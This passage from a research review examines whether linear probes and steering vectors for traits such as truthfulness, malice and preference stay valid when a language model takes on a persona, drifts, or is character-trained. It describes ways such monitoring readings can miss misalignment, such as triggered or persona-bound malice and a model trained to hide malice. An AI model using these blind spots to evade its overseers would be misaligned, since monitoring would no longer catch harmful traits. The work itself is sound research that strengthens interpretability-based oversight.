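Here φ is the probe's output, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. If the right answer gets 3 and the wrong one gets −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. An offset that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative margin means the probe ranks wrong answers above right ones.

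In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and two examples of wrong answers followed. The margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted to yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise. But Gemma's answers had reversed too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe had probably picked up a confound, the answer the model was about to give.

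Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on the same general questions, asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. Reversing the confound in this way gave them a direction that still worked under that prompt. They then replayed two prepared conversations to the model. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

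| Questions | Right answers with no conversation | Right answers after the conversation | Margin after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| About the model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| About chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The refitted direction still reversed on the questions the conversation was about, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The right answer to that question is debatable, but the less ambiguous chakra questions reversed too. The sign of the margin matches the model's behaviour in all four rows, so the probe still depended on what the model would answer, even after training on opposite day. Testing the probe on general facts in the middle of the conversation would not have revealed this problem.

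The change also comes and goes quickly. When Gemma played two copies of a model arguing over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side it was playing. After the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly undid the reversal, but the margin did not become positive again. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the readings, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness moved them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing while its knowledge stays the same. The debate result supports this conclusion, since a model is unlikely to lose and regain knowledge at every turn. However, they tested only a handful of conversations, and the effect was somewhat weaker in the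 smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one.

Steering can reverse in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, taken just before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Adding this direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely on questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, it worked much as intended both before and after the conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

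In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a milder problem in ordinary question answering. Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer was right, then kept it fixed. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and it fell when the model gave up a right one. Tran takes this to mean that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps. The probe could also still be tracking truth, with every score raised a little by the second turn. Either way, a threshold set on the first turn would be wrong on the second. The result held for this model on new questions and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

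### When role-play leaves the truth reading alone

A factual reading can stay nearly the same when a model takes on a persona. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and tested them on statements that are false today. Charles Darwin would have accepted some of these, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", and rejected others. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled their truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it a convincing Darwin but raised the score of Darwin's false beliefs by only 0.05, leaving them closer to false than to true. When challenged, the model defended such a belief only 14% of the time.

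One possible reason these readings held when the ones in Gemma reversed is that the studies read different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer. The choice of token can matter a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues raised one lie detector's score on role-play from 0.628 to 0.900 by reading the marker that ends the turn instead of the last token of the statement. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the assistant's turn, so the token is probably not the whole explanation. The studies also used different models and different ways of getting the model into a role. In the chakras conversation, the model appears to have argued for its claims over several turns, which may commit it more than a description of a character does. Asking Gemma the historical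 questions after a long conversation in character would help to decide between these explanations.

Identity training did change the readings. Open Character Training, from Maiya and colleagues, raised the scores of Darwin-style false beliefs by 0.124, and the models defended these beliefs 62% of the time. For comparison, emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28. Open Character Training also moved the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on the character-trained models, and their average cosine similarity with the original probe was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on a character.

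Because of this movement, the original probe did not show a real effect. The new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, such as continental drift. The models' behaviour agreed with the new probes, as the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. A researcher who used only the original probe would have concluded that training had not changed the model's view of these facts. The same could happen with a malice direction extracted before identity training and read afterwards. Refitting the probe guards against this but may pick up new confounds, so it is safest to report both the original and refitted readings.

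### A preference direction that follows the persona

The best evidence that a direction can keep working in other personas comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and recorded which task it chose. They used the choices to compute a utility for each task, a number for how strongly the model favours it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87.

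They then told the model to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys other people's suffering. The test used 500 pairs of exchanges in which the model fulfils either a harmful request or a harmless version of it. The probe's reading was 4.52 lower on the harmful exchanges than on the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross. The difference did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which mostly represents what a text is about, so the topic of the tasks can't easily explain the change. On the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but did not reverse.

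Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. A probe that only tracked its training persona's preferences would do fairly well on any persona with similar preferences, so they used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as the baseline. For the assistant and Kross, this baseline is −0.146, and the assistant's probe reached +0.243. The probes beat the baseline in all 42 combinations. Steering carried over more strongly. Adding the assistant's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas.

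These results show a modest overlap in how the model represents different personas' preferences. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in Kross's preferences. Across pairs of personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing, and at 0.674 with those of the persona the probe came from. So a probe used on a different persona still mostly tracks the original persona's preferences. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the preference representation as largely shared across personas. Gilg and colleagues now say that some preference information transfers, which fits these results better.

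Probes transfer even less reliably when the persona is trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B into a sadist that picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The assistant's probe had almost no correlation with the sadist's preferences (−0.10), nor did the sadist's probe with the assistant's preferences (+0.05). But in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven character-trained models, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may use a shared representation for different personas, while larger models keep them separate. If so, transfer in small models is weak evidence that the same readings can be trusted in large ones.

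The preference direction probably represents what the current character favours. It can't represent harmlessness, because it gives higher readings for harm when Kross is speaking. It doesn't represent evil either, because steering along it raised the evil persona's evilness score from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the assistant's at the bottom of the scale. If so, the reading keeps its meaning across personas, but its implications for safety reverse when the character favours harm. The factuality direction in Gemma may likewise mark what counts as true for the current role.

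A malice direction might depend on the role in the same way. If it captures role-play as well as malice, the reading would be too low for a persona that is cruel by nature, because that persona is not playing a role when it is cruel. This is speculative, but a researcher could test it by comparing kind and cruel answers from a cruel persona. If the kind answers raise the reading, the direction is measuring departure from character.

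### Extracting the trait again in each persona

The obvious response is to extract the direction separately for each persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, does this for trait directions under prompted personas. The direction for a single trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They accompanied differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering directions may work less well as a model moves away from the standard assistant persona, which is when monitoring matters most.

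Noël found that rewording the prompts also changes the extracted direction, so a difference between two extractions is weak evidence on its own. To show an effect of persona, the directions from two personas should differ more than those from two sets of prompts within one persona. The differences are less likely to be noise because they are linked with steering and probe performance. But a confound is still possible, because each persona prompt has its own vocabulary and tone, which could affect the extraction, the steering and the probes together.

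### The Assistant Axis and the default calibration

If readings depend on the persona, it would help to know when a model has left its default one. Lu and colleagues built a measure for this, called the Assistant Axis. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and for each role averaged the activations over the answers in which the model fully took it on. They also averaged the activations when the model answered the same questions without a role. The Assistant Axis is this default average minus the average over all the roles. It lies close to the main axis along which the roles differ (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model), and the default assistant sits near one end of that main axis.

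Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the conversation was about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even though the users weren't trying to trick them. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. So a model can leave the default region within a single turn, and a practical question can bring it back.

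Models may be more prone to drift in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares 23 models from 10 organisations in long sessions of agentic coding, where the model carries out programming work itself. It reports substantial drift in some models, mostly in their tone and how they talk about themselves. Compacting the context to save space did not reliably reset the drift. These results measure behaviour, not how far any internal reading moved, but they suggest that drift is not limited to the three open models.

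Drift changes a trait reading by shifting its offset. If a trait direction has a cosine of −0.3 with the Assistant Axis and the model moves 10 units away from the assistant end, the reading rises by 3, even if nothing specific to the trait has changed. Lu and colleagues found that traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" point towards the assistant end, while "subversive" and "dramatic" point away from it. Many undesirable traits will therefore seem to increase together when a conversation turns emotional or strange.

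The same arithmetic is a problem for the integration claim. Suppose identity training only keeps a model nearer the assistant end of the axis. If the directions for malice, deceit and recklessness point away from that end, their readings would all fall together, as if a shared misaligned cause had weakened. A researcher can test this explanation by checking whether readings for harmless traits that also point away from the assistant end, such as theatricality, fell by the amount their cosines with the axis predict. *Many Are My Names* (2026) makes a related correction when studying which internal features move a model between the assistant and other personas. It subtracts the movement a feature causes only through its cosine with the axis, and uses the axis as a measuring scale without assuming it is the one true assistant direction.

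Distance from the assistant is related to harm, so subtracting the axis from every reading would remove some relevant information. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model's position on the axis during one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful answers on the next. But the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A researcher can use the axis to detect that the default calibration no longer applies, but not to identify which character has replaced the assistant. It would be better to compare readings from similar conversations, for example by judging a malice reading from a therapy conversation against readings from harmless answers in other therapy conversations.

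### What a low reading in assistant mode supports

Most readings used to assess training come from the default assistant answering neutral prompts. A low reading there is evidence that the assistant lacks the trait, but only weak evidence about other personas. The assistant's probe can fail badly on another persona. It was useless on the fine-tuned sadist, a model with strong and measurable preferences for harm. In the extreme case, misalignment appears only under a trigger, and readings taken without the trigger could miss it.

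Averaging over many conversations doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on both how often a persona appears and how strongly it shows the trait. Suppose a malicious persona has a reading of 10 and takes over in 1% of conversations, while the assistant has a reading of 0. The average is 0.1. If identity training makes the takeover ten times rarer, the average falls to 0.01, though the persona is as malicious as before. The model would be safer, but it would still have the trait. Researchers who claim that a trait is absent should therefore name the personas in which they took the reading and have evidence that the direction still registers the trait in each one. They can test this by prompting each persona to show the trait and checking that the reading rises.

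### One trait encoded twice, or two traits?

Suppose malice has one direction when the model is the assistant and another when it plays a ruthless strategist. The model may have a single trait that it encodes differently in the two personas, or two traits that produce similar behaviour. We can't tell which from the cosine between the directions. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the probes for the seven personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, but each probe still worked to some extent on the other personas.

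Two probes can have dissimilar weights and still give the same readings. Suppose that two entries of the activation are always equal. A probe that uses only the first has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has weights (0, 1). The cosine between these weights is 0, but the probes always give the same reading. The difference of means, however, is proportional to (1, 1) in any persona, because both entries change by the same amount. Dissimilar difference-of-means directions are therefore better evidence than dissimilar probe weights that the activations themselves behave differently, provided that the directions differ by more than a change of wording would produce.

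Testing each direction in the other persona is more informative. If the assistant's malice direction predicts which of the strategist's answers are malicious better than the similarity of their behaviour would lead us to expect, the two personas share something. A failure is harder to interpret. Mahadik and Skapars found that their sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and that probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Restricting the probes to persona axes narrowed that gap, so the probes caused at least part of the original failure.

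A stronger test would use harmless traits to learn how changing the persona generally changes a trait's direction. A researcher would extract directions for, say, 50 harmless traits in both personas, fit one linear map from the assistant's directions to the strategist's, and apply it to the assistant's malice direction. If the result matches the strategist's malice direction about as well as it does for harmless traits left out of the fit, the simplest explanation is that both malice directions encode the same trait. If the map works for the harmless traits but fails for malice, it becomes more likely that they encode different traits. The workshop study found that the differences are consistent across traits, which gives some reason to think such a map might exist.

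A matching encoding could still have separate causes, so testing the integration and separation claims also requires an intervention. Ablation may not be sensitive enough for this test. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma, 98 to 99% of its choices stayed the same, even though steering along that direction had controlled them. If ablation also has no effect in the assistant persona, finding no effect in the strategist persona would mean little.

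Training is a more promising intervention. Researchers could train the malice out of the strategist alone, using examples that never involve the assistant, and then measure how much malice remains in the assistant when provoked. A large drop would suggest that the malice in both personas has a shared cause, and no drop would suggest separate causes. The experiment needs two controls. Researchers would have to check that the model can still play the strategist, since it may have stopped taking on the role. They would also have to train a comparison model by the same amount against a harmless trait of the strategist, because any fine-tuning might make the assistant slightly less malicious.

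## Does successful steering show that a direction is the trait?

The reading along a trait direction might rise with malice even if the direction doesn't help produce it, just as a thermometer's reading rises with a fever it doesn't cause. Steering looks like a way to test this, because if adding the direction makes the model's answers malicious, the direction apparently does more than register malice. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes steering as a stronger causal test than reading alone.

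*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim, using refusal as its example: that certain activations predict refusal, that changing them changes how often the model refuses, and that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it in fact answered. Evidence for one does not establish the next. A steering experiment supports the second kind of claim, for the prompts tested. The claim "This direction is the model's malice" goes further, because it is about how malice arises without steering.

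### Steerability and what an average hides

To say how well steering works, researchers need a number for behaviour. With multiple-choice questions they can use the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

$$m(\lambda) = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the answer that shows the trait, $y^{-}$ is the other answer, and λ is the steering strength. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line for m against λ. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of steering raises the trait answer's lead by 2, and a negative slope means steering towards the trait pushes the model away from it.

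Consider four questions at three strengths:

| Question | m at λ = −1 | m at λ = 0 | m at λ = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The average rises steadily, but half the questions move away from the trait. On the fourth question, the model would have chosen the trait answer without steering, and steering towards the trait made it choose a different one. A paper that reported only the last row would count this as a success.

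Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to look at this variation input by input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona or attitudes. For each question they recorded the activation at the answer token, once with the trait answer filled in and once with the other answer, and took the mean difference across questions as the direction. They then steered the models on new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

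The slopes varied widely within every dataset. Some directions, such as the one for a kind of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), worked on most inputs. In several other datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In the dataset for a preference for immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters instead of spreading around one typical value.

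The answer format caused part of the variation in steerability. Tan and colleagues randomised which answer was "A" and which was "B", and did the same for "Yes" and "No", so the difference between the tokens should have cancelled out of the direction. Models were still easier to steer towards the trait answer when it had one label than when it had the other, and the favoured label varied between datasets. Randomising the labels removes a token's average contribution to the direction, but it can't ensure that the direction works equally well whichever label the trait answer has. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

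When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt to show or suppress the trait, steering with the same direction generally still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. Identity training is meant to change unsteered behaviour, so a steering test done before training is not enough to validate a direction for use afterwards.

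### What predicts reliable steering?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined why steering works much better on some datasets than others, using 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. Two properties of the contrast set predicted how well steering worked. The first is how closely the training differences agree. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector, and Braun measured the cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them. When the cosines were high, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs in the opposite direction from the one intended.

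Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the size of the disagreement can be estimated by comparing the length of a typical difference with the length of the mean difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a set had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines with the mean of about 0.5 and below 0.25. So even in the most steerable datasets, the trait direction only roughly describes what changes in any one pair.

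The other predictor is how well the two sides separate along the direction. Braun projected the training activations onto it and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2})}},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the readings on each side. If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 1, then d′ is 2 and the two sides overlap little. If the variances are 16, d′ is 0.5, and adding the mean difference to an activation without the trait often leaves it well inside the range of ordinary trait-free activations.

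Trained classifiers completely separated the two sides even in datasets that gave poor steering. This is weak evidence that the trait was there and only the choice of direction was at fault, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and plotted those same activations. With so many more entries than examples, a classifier can separate almost any labelling.

Changing the prompts used to extract directions did not make steering reliable. Braun tried seven types of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples of the trait. For the same trait, the cosines between directions from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar and no type was clearly best. With each type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29 and 43% of inputs overall. Braun concludes that the prompts give different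 linear approximations to one underlying representation, and that reliability depends on how close to linear that representation is.

The results for datasets fit this conclusion, since a trait that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others. The results for individual inputs fit it less well. Directions from different prompt types often worked on different questions, and the direction extracted from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. If all the directions approximated the same thing, we would expect them to work on more of the same questions. They may instead pick up different parts of the trait, or different confounds that raise the same answers on average.

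Braun's result still stands for multiple-choice questions but is largely untested for free text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in open-ended text and found no relation between vector separation and success (r = −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun, but they measured separation by the size of the difference between the two sides without dividing by the spread, so two sides that overlap heavily could still count as well separated. They also measured success by the trait score after steering instead of the change that steering caused, so a trait the model already showed could score highly even if steering had no effect on it.

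In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that separate the examples very well but suppress the concept when added, across inputs in general. They found them in three models and for five concepts, including corrigibility and short-sightedness. Reversals like those in Tan's experiments mostly occur with directions that separate the examples poorly. This finding is a more serious difficulty because it shows that even a good reading does not guarantee the right sign.

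These directions belong to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, whereas trait readings usually come from the whole residual stream. Adding such a direction raises the reading in its own head but lowers the readings in later heads that also detect the concept. Torop and colleagues used this pattern to decide which signs to flip without generating any text, and flipping them improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. They treat the pattern as a diagnostic and leave its cause open. The head may detect the concept and then suppress it. If a head did this for malice, a high reading there would be accurate, but it would mean that the model was suppressing malice.

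### Why many directions can have the same effect

Even a direction that steers every input correctly is not the only one that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Venkatesh and Kurapath, sets this out formally. For a small enough push, the effect of steering on the output logits o is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

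The matrix J records how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. Suppose that some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same outputs as steering with v. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, so infinitely many directions are equivalent, and no experiment that looks only at outputs can pick out the right one.

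The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering has some effect on the output. It also requires an inert direction to exist.

For example, suppose activations have three entries and only the first two affect the output. Steering with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 0, 5) then has identical effects, although the cosine between them is only 0.2. When both directions are scaled to length one, an activation of (0, 0, 2) has a reading of 0 on the first and almost 2 on the second. If training changed that 2 to 0, the second reading would fall to 0 but the model would behave exactly as before. A researcher might then claim that the trait is absent, based on a direction that had passed its steering test.

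Comparisons between directions have the same problem. If only the first two coordinates affect the output, the parts of (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) that affect it are perpendicular, but the full vectors have a cosine of 0.96, which would suggest integration. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) have the same effect, but their cosine of −0.92 would suggest opposition. All of these directions would pass steering tests.

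It is less clear how closely real models resemble the example. A model has many more possible output tokens than activation entries, so there may be no exactly inert direction. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that is inert on one prompt may affect the output on another. Full equivalence would require the same outputs on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most of the space is inert in practice, and they estimate the size of the inert part from how activations varied over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 independent directions, so nearly all of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked inert however the model used them.

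Their steering tests have a similar weakness. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, with and without a random perpendicular direction added. Classifiers found little difference in the resulting text, with average effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.131 standard deviations. But on Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length as the truthfulness vector moved the logits by 118, compared with 113 for the truthfulness vector itself. The paper points out that, on Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction changed the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the vector with a random one. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long.

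These experiments show that a coarse measure of a trait can miss large changes in the output, not that the outputs are the same. That is still a problem, because researchers usually validate a trait direction with coarse scores from a judge model. Averages of such scores could not distinguish the very different directions that Braun's seven prompt types had produced.

A researcher can reduce the problem by giving less weight to directions that barely affect later computation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does this by restricting linear probes to the directions with the largest downstream effects. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probes improved substantially. The original probes had evidently relied partly on directions that predicted the concept but had little effect on later computation.

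### What success leaves open

Even when steering works, the effect may be one that the model never produces by itself.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing a direction can affect the output as if the direction were the trait, even though the model ordinarily computes the trait elsewhere. The paper studies patching, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose that one entry of the activation varies with the trait but nothing later in the network uses it, while a second entry can strongly affect the output but never varies. Patching along the diagonal between them carries the first entry's variation into the second, which changes the output. In a real model, patching such a direction reduced a measure of the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole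 component that contained it changed the measure by only 8%, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Wu and others have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

A difference of means is less prone to this illusion than a direction trained to change the output, because an activation entry that never varies adds nothing to the difference. Steering can still push activations outside their usual range, where later layers may respond in ways they normally wouldn't. In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores rose at low steering strengths and fell again at higher ones, while coherence dropped throughout. A result that appears only at strengths just below the point where the text becomes incoherent is poor evidence about the unsteered model.

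Ablation tests more directly whether a model relies on a direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predicted when a model would give way and change its answer. Ablation had no detectable effect in two of the three models, where the directions had validation scores of 0.632 (significantly better than chance) and 0.710. In the third, where the score was 0.778, it reduced the changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but these results show that a direction can predict a behaviour significantly better than chance without having a detectable role in producing it. Steering can also work when ablation has little effect. The preference direction controlled Gemma's choices under steering, but Gilg and colleagues found that removing it hardly affected them.

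A researcher could also compare the effect of steering with natural variation in the reading. Suppose that, across ordinary conversations, malicious answers are 10 percentage points more common when the malice reading is one unit higher. If the direction carries the trait, adding one unit by steering should have a similar effect. A much smaller effect would suggest that the reading mostly tracks a cause elsewhere. This comparison needs conversations matched for topic and persona, but it tests steering at strengths that occur naturally in the model.

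Successful steering is also weak evidence for the integration claim. If adding a malice direction also makes a model deceitful, the two traits might share a cause, or steering might have made the model play a villain, who is expected to have both. Steering toward harmless villainous traits, such as theatrical menace without harmful intent, would help distinguish these explanations. If this raises deceit just as much, the villain role explains the result.

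### What failure leaves open

A failed steering experiment is also hard to interpret. The direction may come from a bad contrast set, in which case a better set might produce one that works. Or the model may already show the trait as strongly as the measure allows. In their audit of 53 traits, Zeng and colleagues plotted how far each trait rose under steering against its score without steering, and found a cluster of traits that were strong by default and had little room to rise. For those traits, little or no rise under steering doesn't mean the direction is wrong. Steering away from the trait would be a fairer test.

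Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final output step to its intermediate activations and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. In Gemma-2-2B, it never did in the first 16 layers for any of five kinds of question, including arithmetic and capital cities. A small nonlinear network could still recover most of the answers from activations in the middle of the model. Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect, but steering at a late layer changed the model's answers. A researcher who had tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no representation of the answers. Steering along a single direction could likewise fail for a trait that the model has but encodes nonlinearly.

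Even at the right layer, detecting a concept and steering it may require different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions in three models and finds that the best one for detecting a concept is almost never the best one for steering it. The best steering direction is closer to the difference of means. So if a good probe steers poorly, that doesn't show that its readings are wrong.

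Some readings may be accurate because they detect a result instead of a cause. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven attempts to find a direction that would make a model answer correctly, starting from a signal that predicts whether its answer will be right. All seven changed the outputs, but none consistently improved them. The tests were small, but the failure is unsurprising, because producing the signal that goes with a correct answer would not supply a missing step in the calculation. A malice reading could likewise detect that the model has already settled on a harmful answer, in which case it would be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

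### The case for steering as evidence

Successful steering is still some evidence, because its average effects are often much larger than an arbitrary disturbance would cause. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving Qwen2-7B from one end of a correctness direction to the other changed its performance on 617 held-out questions by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. So correctness can sometimes be steered, despite the seven failed attempts.

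Misaligned traits also seem easier to steer than most. Bas and Novak found that steering did about as well as prompting for misaligned behaviours, with average trait scores of 71.3 and 69.4, but much worse for imitating public figures, with 51.4 against 89.1. Sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination were among the traits that steering increased most. However, average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3, so some of the high scores may come from text that no longer answers the question. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), which tests 36 vectors, similarly finds that traits affecting the whole structure and style of a text steer most reliably, and that unusual or localised styles steer worst.

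Reversals on individual inputs matter less when researchers want an average than when they are monitoring a single conversation. Researchers comparing a model before and after identity training over thousands of prompts can tolerate many exceptions, provided that the mix of prompts stays the same and training does not change which inputs are exceptions. Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths, and strengths high enough to move nearly all of them often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

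The best argument for steering is that researchers can often predict where it will work. Braun's two measures need only the training activations, so anyone who extracts a malice direction can compute them before steering the model. Billa's measure predicted the maximum steering effect across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Scores from a small Qwen model also predicted steering in Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

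Billa's measure requires single-token answers, though, and no single token represents malice. It works because a direction steers well when it already points towards the right output token. For a trait, this would be a reason for caution, since a direction could make cruel words more likely without affecting whatever leads the model to choose a cruel plan. Braun's measures apply more directly to trait directions, and they would be most useful if researchers reported them for every trait they compare. If the training differences agree closely for malice but not for deceit, a low cosine between the two directions may only mean that the deceit direction summarises its own examples poorly.

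## Can a reading reveal conduct that the model does not describe or refuses to show?

Most trait directions start from an instruction to show the trait or a description of someone who has it. Such a direction could capture how the model talks about a trait but not how it acts. It would then fail when the model's account of itself is wrong, which is when a reading is most needed.

Models' accounts of their own behaviour are often wrong. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters' scores of the models' behaviour correlated at 0.51 with a judge model's scores, but at only 0.09 with the models' questionnaire answers. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, got closer agreement between self-description and behaviour from 11 models by asking about a specific task in the same conversation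 as the task. The correlation averaged 0.40 over three of their four tasks. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, agreement on sycophancy fell sharply. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but their behaviour still didn't match those descriptions.

### Nine ways to build a direction for risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues later studied risk-taking and looked for this gap inside four open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and the size of each gain and loss, then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it states how many times it would pump a balloon that earns money with each pump and bursts at an unknown point.

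Two questionnaires measured self-reported risk-taking. DOSPERT asks how likely one is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The Big Five Inventory never mentions risk, so its scores were combined into the profile typical of human risk-takers, who are more outgoing and open than average, and less agreeable, less conscientious and less neurotic.

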